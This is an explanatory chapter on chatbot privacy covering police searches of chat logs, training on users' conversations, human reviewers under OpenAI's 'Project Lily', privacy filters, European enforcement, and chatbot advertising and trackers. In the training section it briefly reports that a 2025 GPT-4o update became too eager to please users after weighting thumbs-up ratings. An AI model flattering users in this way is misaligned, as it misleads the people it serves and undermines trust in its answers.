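Most requests for chat logs start with a suspect, but police can also start with particular words and ask who typed them. In 2020, Denver detectives investigating an arson that had killed five people asked Google for everyone who had searched for the address of the house in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to three teenagers. In 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

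Homeland Security's 2025 warrant for an OpenAI user's data reportedly worked in a similar way. Agents were trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover officer about prompts he had given ChatGPT. The prompts were so unusual that very few people could have typed them.

A demand for the identity of everyone who had asked a chatbot "how to get abortion pills", one of EFF's examples of a sensitive prompt, would identify a huge number of people, nearly all of them not suspected of any crime. EFF argues that such demands, like geofence warrants, often fail the constitutional test for a warrant. It wants AI providers to promise to fight them in court and to publish how many they receive. OpenAI's rules require a request to identify accounts "unambiguously", which appears to rule out most such searches, but a court could still order one.

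Chat logs would also allow broader searches than Google's records did. The Denver detectives needed to know the address, but a language model can find chats by their meaning, such as anger at a particular politician or plans to cross a state border for an abortion, however each user phrased it. Google can now tell the police that it no longer holds the location histories they want, whereas OpenAI holds the chats and its safety software already searches them by meaning every day.

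## Training on users' conversations and the people who read them

Nora's AI provider can train its next model on nearly all of her conversations, most of which the police will never ask for. Training also involves human readers, and OpenAI alone pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and judge the chatbot's replies.

### What a conversation teaches a model

Developers first train a language model on web pages, books and other text, most of which is finished work. This text includes many good letters to landlords, but rarely the requests that led to them or the drafts the tenants rejected. Chat logs include the requests and rejected drafts too. If a user answers a suggestion with "I can't ask my sister, she'd tell him", she shows that the reply failed and explains why. A tester paid to invent questions probably wouldn't have thought of that problem. OpenAI's *How your data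 is used to improve model performance* lists exposure to real problems and a better understanding of users' needs and preferences as benefits of this data.

One standard way to use preferences starts with pairs of replies to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score r, so that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B is

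1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

The result of training depends on whose preferences the developer uses. Users tend to like flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too eager to please. The update had this effect partly because OpenAI had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Paid reviewers with written criteria can correct for this, but they have to read the conversations.

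Chats also give developers new text as other sources run short. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that developers say they have already collected as much English text from the web as they can, and that more websites now block the software that collects it.

### What six companies told their users

King and colleagues at Stanford examined how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI described their use of chats. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers read each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect any documents the chatbot showed its users. They sorted the contents of 28 documents by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. Because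 the study relied on the companies' disclosures, it can't establish how they actually used chats.

All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic made just before publication. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. They found no clear way for users to opt out at Amazon or Meta. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent on this point for Google. Some companies also used data from their other products. Microsoft listed data from its Bing search engine and from people's interactions with ads, and Meta listed posts and photos but excluded private messages.

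Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. The other companies may do this without saying so in these documents, but then users have no way to know.

Companies kept chats for widely varying lengths of time. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months. If a human reviewer had seen a chat, however, Google kept it for three years, detached from the user's account. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta said it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests, reasons that could cover almost anything.

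The companies also differed over children. Anthropic required users to be adults but didn't verify their ages. Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't say whether they trained on teenagers' chats, and King and colleagues infer that they probably do, as they do with adults' chats.

Nora would not have learned most of this from a single privacy policy. The researchers needed six documents for OpenAI alone. They add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the subsidiary pages, which contain much of the detail about AI.

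Companies that buy AI services for their staff get better terms. The six developers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees to share it. Google made the same distinction between free and paying users of Gmail.

### Why the default matters

Most people never change a default, particularly one with no visible effect on the product. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 5% of them change the training setting, whatever its default. The provider gets the chats of 25 million people if training is off by default and 475 million, or 19 times as many, if it is on.

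It is less clear that a provider needs 19 times as many people, since even 25 million produce far more conversation than any staff could read. But volunteers may differ from other users. Perhaps more of them are programmers and fewer have just found a lump. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer Nora well has a reason to want conversations from people who would never volunteer them. This is probably the best argument for training by default, but it depends on the default collecting data from people who would have said no if asked.

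OpenAI labels the setting that allows training on users' chats "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues consider an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off. But one person's chats make no measurable difference to the model, so one person who turns the setting off does other users no noticeable harm.

### Anthropic changes its mind

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only with their explicit consent. heise online's *Opt-out required* notes that this had set it apart from its competitors. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, which makes it a good test of whether a company's values can restrain it when it has an incentive to collect data.

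In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training on the chats and coding sessions of people with Free, Pro and Max accounts unless they opted out. Existing users saw a pop-up with a switch labelled "Help improve Claude", already turned on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning it off agreed to training. Press reports at the time gave the deadline for choosing as 28 September, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives 8 October. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

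Anthropic extended the retention period from 30 days to five years for people who agreed. The 30-day period, which Anthropic had adopted in an earlier policy revision, still applies to those who refuse. Business, government and education customers kept their existing terms.

Anthropic said the data would make its models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It said keeping the data longer would help with both. The safety argument has some merit, because a detector needs examples of ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones, and some scams develop over months. But a sample of chats would probably be enough for that, and Anthropic keeps the chats of everyone who leaves the switch on.

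Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, was sceptical of these reasons and suspected that Anthropic needed the data to keep up with its competitors. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* reports objections that the change makes users responsible for protecting themselves, and that the longer retention period makes sharing sensitive information riskier. It also notes that turning the switch off later doesn't remove a user's chats from models Anthropic has already trained.

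In some respects Anthropic handled the change well. *Anthropic Privacy Update* notes that the FTC had warned AI companies not to obscure important policy changes, and Anthropic's pop-up was hard to miss because every user had to answer it. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations in future training. Users could also refuse, whereas WhatsApp's users had no comparable way to do so in 2021.

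But the pop-up is also the strongest evidence against Anthropic. Anthropic was going to interrupt every user anyway, so it could have shown two equal buttons and recorded the answers. It is hard to see why it turned the switch on in advance except to get more people to agree. No regulator required the change, and Anthropic had operated for years without it. So a company's concern for safety doesn't reliably restrain its use of data. It can even give the company another reason to collect more, as it did here, because old conversations help to train abuse detectors.

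### The rules in late 2026

A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for consumers. The table's information on OpenAI comes from the company's explanation of its training practices and its guide to consumer data as it stood in December 2026. The information on Anthropic comes from the company's announcement and the summary of its January 2026 privacy policy in ConductAtlas' *No Sale of Personal Data*.

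| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves training on | May train on the chat | May train on the chat and keep it for five years |
| User turns training off | Doesn't train on new chats | Doesn't train on new chats; keeps them for 30 days |
| User rates a reply | May train on the whole conversation, even if training is off | May train on it, even if training is off, and keep it for five years |
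| User deletes a chat | Erases it within 30 days, with exceptions | Won't use it for future training |
| Business account | Doesn't train unless the customer agrees | Doesn't apply the consumer terms |

The exceptions could easily surprise Nora. If she has turned training off but clicks the thumbs-down button under a useless answer about her lump, OpenAI may train on everything she wrote in that conversation. Anthropic may also train on conversations that its safety systems have flagged, even if the user has turned training off.

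Deletion also has limits, because OpenAI doesn't promise to erase a chat that it has already de-identified by removing names and other identifiers and separating it from the account. If OpenAI de-identifies Nora's conversation for training on Monday and she deletes it on Tuesday, OpenAI may still keep its copy. Temporary chats are safer in this respect because OpenAI doesn't train on them and keeps them for up to 30 days.

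### Project Lily

Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (404 Media, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with whole conversations attached. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts.

The reviewers rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises the investigation, says they check whether a reply answers the question and look for emojis, condescension, flattery and stock AI phrases. They also penalise ChatGPT for pretending to be human, for example by saying "as a chef, I like to...". The work reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. The project is separate from the safety reviews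 that can lead OpenAI to call the police.

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers don't see usernames but do see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary can include what someone has used the chatbot for and roughly where they live. Reviewers need some of this to judge a personalised reply, but it partly undoes the protection from removing names, because it links a person's conversations much as AOL's numbers linked each person's searches. If Nora asks only for a soup recipe, the reviewer could still learn that she is a school accountant who is thinking of leaving her husband.

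### What the filter removes

Before reviewers see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove personal information. The version OpenAI released to the public looks for eight kinds of text: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test, it found about 98% of the personal details.

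If each conversation contains three such details and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, about 6% of conversations, or roughly 59,000 in a million, will keep at least one. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and makes more mistakes when it has little context, especially in short texts. It also warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

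The eight categories are a bigger limitation than the errors, because none of them covers illness, debt or a failing marriage. The public version could work perfectly on Nora's four paragraphs and still keep the lump, the $9,000 and her plan to leave her husband. OpenAI uses a modified version internally, which may remove more.

It can't remove everything, though, because a conversation's value for training comes largely from the details that make it private. A reviewer who doesn't know about the debt, for example, can't judge advice about when to mention it. OpenAI's heavy redactions in the New York Times case caused the same problem.

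### Approved reading and snooping

A Project Lily reviewer who reads Nora's conversation and rates the reply is doing his job. His reading is company use because OpenAI decided to have conversations reviewed. It would become insider misuse if he recognised her and told her husband, or saved the conversation for himself. The two problems need different remedies. Access controls can limit insider misuse, but they don't help a user who objects to strangers reading her chats at all.

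Assigning conversations to reviewers is safer in one way than the open access at Uber and Ring, because reviewers who can't search can't look up a neighbour. To illustrate the remaining risk with invented numbers, suppose 500 reviewers each read 100 conversations a day for 250 days a year, or 12.5 million in all. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million users who each have 200 conversations a year, and OpenAI picks conversations at random. Nora would then have only about a 1.4% chance of a reviewer reading at least one of her conversations in a given year, but reviewers would read conversations from about 12 million people.

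If each reviewer knows 500 ChatGPT users, one of them would, about seven times a year, open a conversation written by someone they know. This would happen more often if reviewers mostly read conversations from their own country. The reviewer might not recognise the person, but the memory summary would make recognising them easier.

OpenAI says in its guide that it logs and monitors all access to users' content and requires privacy training. But logs are of little use for catching a reviewer who misuses what he reads, because he has a reason to open everything he receives. The one known unauthorised disclosure from Project Lily is the leak that exposed it, in which somebody let a journalist see users' real prompts. That person probably helped users, but the leak also showed that prompts could get out.

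In 2025, four Meta contractors told Business Insider that people routinely gave the company's chatbot their names, phone numbers and email addresses, and sometimes sent selfies or explicit photos. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that the contractors had worked for several technology companies and said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects. King and colleagues add that the journalists identified at least one user from the material. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see, but that its policies allow those working on personalisation to see certain personal information.

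Human review of users' data is older than chatbots. In 2019 journalists revealed that contractors were listening to recordings from Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Xbox, and that Facebook was paying people to transcribe users' audio chats. Facebook paused its programme, and Apple suspended its own and later resumed it only for people who opted in, so publicity can change this practice. But Apple lost little by asking first because it makes most of its money from devices, whereas AI providers expect to gain more from the data.

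### Did users know?

Cox asked one person who works with the prompts whether users know that humans read their chats, and the person said "No". 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this. OpenAI didn't answer before publication, but afterward pointed to a help page.

OpenAI's guide does disclose that staff or contractors may read a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. King and colleagues had also found references to human review in OpenAI's documents in 2025. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review, but this advice is difficult to follow because the product's usefulness depends on what people tell it. Nora, for example, can't get help with her debt and her marriage without mentioning them.

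Soon after the report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their chats, because workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI can point to its help pages, and the plaintiffs will presumably answer that hardly anyone reads them. The plaintiffs have a loose precedent in the Gmail litigation, where Judge Koh found Google's disclosures too unclear to establish consent.

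European law is stricter about notice. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't work out whose data it is. On that reasoning, hiding usernames from the contractors doesn't excuse OpenAI from telling Europeans that contractors will receive their data.

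Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. It says it reviews only the chats of users who have the training setting on, and removes account identifiers first. Since Anthropic preset that setting to on, some of those users probably don't know that they agreed. Google tells Gemini users more plainly that humans review some of their saved chats.

In a second lawsuit, filed on 13 October 2026, a parent in Hawaii sued OpenAI on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16 and asked the court to let the case cover children across the country. The parent argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, so OpenAI never had valid permission to train on their chats. The parent also says that children need only give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the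 plaintiffs want restitution, including a stake in the company. OpenAI lets parents control training on a teenager's account only if the accounts are linked.

No court has ruled on these claims. The children's case may be the more dangerous for OpenAI because clearer disclosures won't help if a child can't agree to the terms.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

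The full investigation lasted until December 2024, when the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. It had found that OpenAI trained on personal data without a legal basis, explained its practices poorly, and failed to check users' ages or report the March 2023 breach to the regulator, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

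OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026) and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court considered only the first ground, that the Garante had no jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT or when the breach occurred, but it set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. The court held that the Irish regulator had jurisdiction once the subsidiary was set up (Rijo, *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*).

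Without this rule, a company could face contradictory demands from 27 regulators. But the ruling also means that a company can change its regulator in the middle of an investigation by opening an office, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes this as a structural weakness of European enforcement. The authority that now leads on OpenAI was inclined to accept Meta's argument about advertising until its counterparts overruled it.

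The court didn't decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful. Gupta notes in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* that Irish scrutiny of the company continues. For now OpenAI owes nothing under the Italian decision, and it still trains on users' conversations by default. The 2023 emergency order achieved more than the fine because it blocked a product OpenAI wanted to sell, and OpenAI made changes within weeks to make it available again.

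The Garante can still act against companies without a main establishment elsewhere in the EU. In 2025 it fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million. It has also fined Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, €158,000 for failures in protecting data and minors (Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*).

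### Rules aimed at chatbots

Europe may make training easier to defend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The amended GDPR would state that a company can rely on its legitimate interest to develop and operate AI if it meets certain safeguards and gives people an unconditional right to object. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned the GDPR already claimed legitimate interest. The proposal would largely confirm what the companies already do, and leave users with the kind of opt-out that few people use.

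Companies adjust to existing European rules. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, did not begin training on profiles and public posts in the EU, Britain, Canada and a few other places until 2025, after it had started everywhere else. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn let people there opt out. Stricter law seems to have given these users a delay and a choice, but LinkedIn still used their data by default.

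In September 2025, the US FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children and how they use or share what people tell their chatbots. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry. They don't allege lawbreaking or limit what a company may do with chats, though the answers can lead to later cases.

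The FTC's rules go further for children under 13, such as the 12-year-old in the Hawaiian family's lawsuit. Since April 2026, companies they cover have needed a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party to train AI. But the rules cover a service meant for the general public only if the company running it knows that a particular user is under 13. A company may avoid knowing this if it asks users to confirm that they are at least 13 and doesn't check.

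State laws cover more people but restrict training very little. California residents can ask a company what data it has collected about them, have it deleted, and limit some uses of sensitive data, but the law doesn't require the company to get their permission before it trains on their chats. Another California law has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. King and colleagues expected little from it, because the summaries can be very general and the law is hard to enforce.

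The newer state chatbot laws mostly concern what the chatbot tells people. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that users are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. New York has a similar law. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots deals with data more directly, barring suppliers from selling or sharing what users type, with some exceptions. A supplier could still train its own model on the conversations. The law also probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot like Nora's unless it presents itself as a therapist.

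States may also become more cautious. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but a legislature that wanted to require consent for training would now have to expect a federal lawsuit as well as opposition from the companies.

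## Advertising in chatbots

A company that trains on a user's chats uses them to improve a product for everybody, whereas a company that sells advertising uses them to influence that user. When Google stopped scanning email for ads, it still had other data about its users, but OpenAI knows its users mainly through their chats. OpenAI's decision to sell ads is therefore a good test of whether business incentives now favour the use of intimate data.

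### Why platforms keep the data to themselves

Advertising platforms usually sell access to an audience and keep the records that define it. A lender can pay to reach people who seem worried about debt, but it doesn't get their names. This gives users some protection, though the platforms' reasons are mostly commercial, because anyone who buys a record can copy it, resell it and stop paying.

Suppose a platform has identified a million people with debt problems, and ten lenders want to reach them. If it sells each lender the list at $2 a name, it earns $20 million once. If it charges each lender $1 per person per year to show them ads, it earns $10 million a year, and by the third year it has earned more than it would have from the sale. Because it has kept the list to itself, it can also still offer lenders something its competitors can't. Facebook had the same reason to stop outside apps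 from copying friends' data. Data brokers sell the records because they have no audience of their own to show ads to.

This incentive makes a provider unlikely to sell chat logs openly, for example by selling Nora's four paragraphs to a lender or her husband. But it gives the provider no reason to limit what it learns about her, because a more accurate profile lets it charge advertisers more to reach her. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) paraphrased OpenAI's first advertising pledges as a promise not to sell people's data but to "lease it in aggregate and target you personally". An advertising company can easily keep a promise never to sell data, because selling it would usually be bad business.

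### Meta's use of AI conversations

Meta added AI conversations to an advertising system it already had. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's exchanges with its AI features, typed or spoken, to personalise the ads and posts they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time.

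Meta says it doesn't choose ads based on what people tell its AI about their religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list closely follows the data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. It covers Nora's lump, but not her debts or her plan to leave her husband, and lenders and divorce lawyers would probably pay well to reach her. Meta's software also has to identify conversations about health before it can exclude them, so the exclusion limits how Meta uses the data but not what it can infer.

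Users can't opt out of having their AI chats used to personalize ads, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). Meta points to its ad preferences, which let people adjust the ads they see but don't keep their chats out of the system. A WhatsApp user can keep her AI chats on WhatsApp from shaping her Facebook and Instagram ads by not linking the accounts. If she links them, she has to avoid Meta AI.

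People in the European Union, Britain and South Korea are exempt from the change (Zoltan, 2026, *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*). Meta said only that it would apply in "most regions" and that the company hoped to extend it everywhere soon. Europe is most likely exempt because Meta lost a long court fight over consent there. Meta notified Americans several weeks in advance, so it is hard to accuse the company of deceiving them.

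### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began showing ads below ChatGPT's answers in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan see them, while more expensive plans and business accounts have none. By 31 August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a two-hundredth of Meta's revenue in 2025, so OpenAI has plenty of room to increase its ad revenue and a strong reason to try. In October it extended the ads to 89 countries and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

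An ad reaches a conversation in four steps:

1. The advertiser sets a maximum bid and writes "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant.
2. OpenAI's software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for ads that match.
3. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that this system runs separately from the one that writes the answers.
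4. The candidates compete in an auction that takes account of both their bids and their relevance.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the language model can follow what a user wants across several messages. A lender's ad could match Nora's conversation even if she never typed the word "loan".

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but in the usual version each ad's score is its bid multiplied by the chance of a click, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a lender bids $5 a click and 1% of people like Nora would click, while a budgeting app bids $3 and 2.5% would click. The lender's bid is worth $50 per thousand showings and the app's is worth $75. The app wins and pays $2 a click,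 so OpenAI earns $50 from those thousand showings.

Now suppose that Nora's past chats reveal the hidden debt, and the lender's chance of a click doubles to 2%. Its bid rises to $100 per thousand showings, so it wins and pays $3.75 a click, which earns OpenAI $75 per thousand showings. Knowing about the debt has raised OpenAI's income from the same space by half, although nobody has sold any data. This increase is G, the gain, in the inequality adapted from Becker, and it grows with how much the provider knows.

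Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI's user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says they never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses. But a click can still hint at what a user was discussing. A lender could aim an ad at conversations about debts hidden from a spouse and put a label in the ad's link, which OpenAI's guide for advertisers allows. The lender can then guess that anyone who arrives through that link was discussing such debts. The guess may be wrong, because an advertiser's description of the conversations it wants only guides the matching. If the visitor fills in a loan application, though, the lender can attach the guess to a name.

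### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, in temporary chats, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Conversations about debt aren't excluded, and lenders can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria for financial services. The health rule covers where an ad appears, but leaves open whether a conversation about a lump can influence an ad shown later under a recipe. Meta's exclusion is clearer on this point because it covers what information may inform an ad.

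Users can turn personalisation off, in which case OpenAI uses only the current chat and basic details such as language and rough location to choose ads. Free users can also remove the ads if they accept fewer messages and give up tools such as image generation. This is a better offer than Meta's in Europe, where users had to pay or agree to personalised ads, but people who want more privacy still have to accept a worse product.

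OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published before the launch, also promised that ads would never influence answers and that the company wouldn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The second promise may be harder to keep, because more messages mean more places for ads. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* identifies advertising as an incentive for chatbot makers to increase engagement. Zoltan points out that outsiders can't check the first promise, and they can't check the second either.

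### How the targeting widened

The January announcement described test ads that would fit a user's "current conversation", though it also mentioned a way to turn off personalisation. By the launch, less than four weeks later, OpenAI was also matching ads to past chats and to how people had reacted to earlier ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting.

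By August advertisers could upload lists of people they wanted to reach, identified by email address, phone number or the advertising code of an Android phone. OpenAI checks which of these belong to ChatGPT users but, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads*, doesn't show the advertiser who matched. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, tested the system by buying two ads that told ChatGPT users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats.

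OpenAI told Cox that an advertiser can aim ads at a list only if at least 25,000 people on it match. Counting only matches guards against someone singling out Nora by adding 24,999 invented addresses to hers. Cox notes that the method is fairly standard in the industry. But OpenAI tells users that its ads draw on "information that stays within ChatGPT", which does not fit a customer list that a shop has uploaded.

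OpenAI also receives information from other websites. Advertisers can install a piece of OpenAI's code, called a pixel, to find out whether people who saw an ad later bought something. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) reports an independent researcher's test of what this code sends. On the researcher's own Android phone, ChatGPT created a cookie containing an identifier tied to the account, and the browser then sent that cookie to OpenAI from 12 commercial sites. In several months of wider traffic, the page addresses that reached OpenAI included one naming a medical condition and another from a service for people in debt.

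OpenAI classed the cookie as analytics, so someone who accepted analytics but refused marketing would apparently still get it. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the researcher's questions about this but didn't answer them. The cookie appeared after only about one session in five, and the method doesn't work on iPhones. The test shows that OpenAI can match the browsing to an account, but according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026), nobody outside the company has seen it do so.

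OpenAI also advertises its own products elsewhere. In April it switched on marketing cookies by default for free users, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports. This lets OpenAI send partners such as social networks a cookie code or a user's scrambled email address. OpenAI says it doesn't send them conversations.

Europeans have more control over personalised ads in ChatGPT than users elsewhere. OpenAI didn't offer them personalised ads at first, and *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires the user's consent for such ads. For ads based only on the current chat, OpenAI relies on its legitimate interest instead. Outside Europe, personalisation is on unless the user turns it off. OpenAI presumably wants to earn money from Europeans just as much, so the law is the best explanation for the difference.

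Each of these changes was small, and OpenAI published help pages about most of them. Zach Edwards, who studies online advertising, told Cox that OpenAI was "boiling the frog". OpenAI says its measures of users' trust have held up throughout, but it hasn't said how it calculates them. Users who never read the help pages would have little reason to lose trust.

### Chatbots without advertising

Other companies have made different choices. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026, according to Zoltan.

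| Chatbot | Advertising | What can shape the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat; with personalisation on, past chats, memories and other Microsoft data |
| Google's AI answers in Search | Yes | The search; with personalisation on, Google's advertising profile |
| Gemini app | Not yet, but Google is hiring someone to introduce it | Nothing |
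| Grok | Promised to advertisers in 2025, with no launch found | Unknown |
| Perplexity | Phased out in late 2025 | Nothing |
| Claude | Ruled out in February 2026 | Nothing |

Anthropic's pledge for Claude is the most explicit. It rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers shaped by advertisers and product placements that users didn't ask for, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and businesses that pay to use its models, and Perplexity also sells subscriptions. Ads would bring such companies some extra income but could make paying customers suspicious, much as Gmail's scanning confused Google's paying customers.

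That incentive is weaker at OpenAI, which also has many paying customers but keeps ads off their plans. A business that buys ChatGPT for its staff has no particular reason to object to ads on the Free plan.

The FTC could act if Anthropic secretly broke its pledge against ads, but Anthropic can openly withdraw the pledge, as it did in 2025 with its rule that it would train on chats only with users' explicit consent. The pledge will probably last as long as subscribers and businesses pay enough to make advertising unattractive.

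### What trackers on chatbot sites receive

A chatbot without ads can still send data to other companies. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots. On each, they opened a new account, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent until the answer was complete. They searched this traffic for the prompt, the conversation's web address and the test user's name and email, including encoded and scrambled versions.

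Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the address or identifying code of the conversation. A code doesn't reveal what someone typed, but it lets the recipient connect later data to the same chat. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on a user's screen to help companies improve their sites. They also sent Clarity the user's name and email. Their privacy policies listed some recipients of data but not Clarity.

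Only Gemini, Meta AI and DuckDuckGo's chatbot, Duck.ai, contacted no third parties. Google and Meta have their own analytics and advertising systems, so they don't need to share what they collect. A test that counts third-party recipients makes them look as private as Duck.ai, even though Meta uses the chats for ads.

Claude's site, by contrast, sent the user's name, email and a keyword from the prompt, "pregnancy", to Intercom, which runs its customer support window. Anthropic's privacy policy describes such recipients in some detail, but someone who chose Claude to avoid advertising might still be surprised that a support company received the keyword.

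Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, and Jazlan and colleagues found no content or identity going to outsiders in those sessions. Their study used one prompt in one browser that doesn't block trackers, and it didn't cover phone apps. Like Bekos and colleagues' larger survey, it found that verbatim leaks affect a minority of sites, while leaks of titles, addresses or codes are common.

In a California lawsuit, a ChatGPT user accuses OpenAI of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case, arguing that the user had consented. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI said its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose information about their use, including prompts, to third parties. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send third parties a code identifying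 the conversation but no text from the prompt. Their finding doesn't settle the case, because the site may have worked differently when the plaintiff used it.

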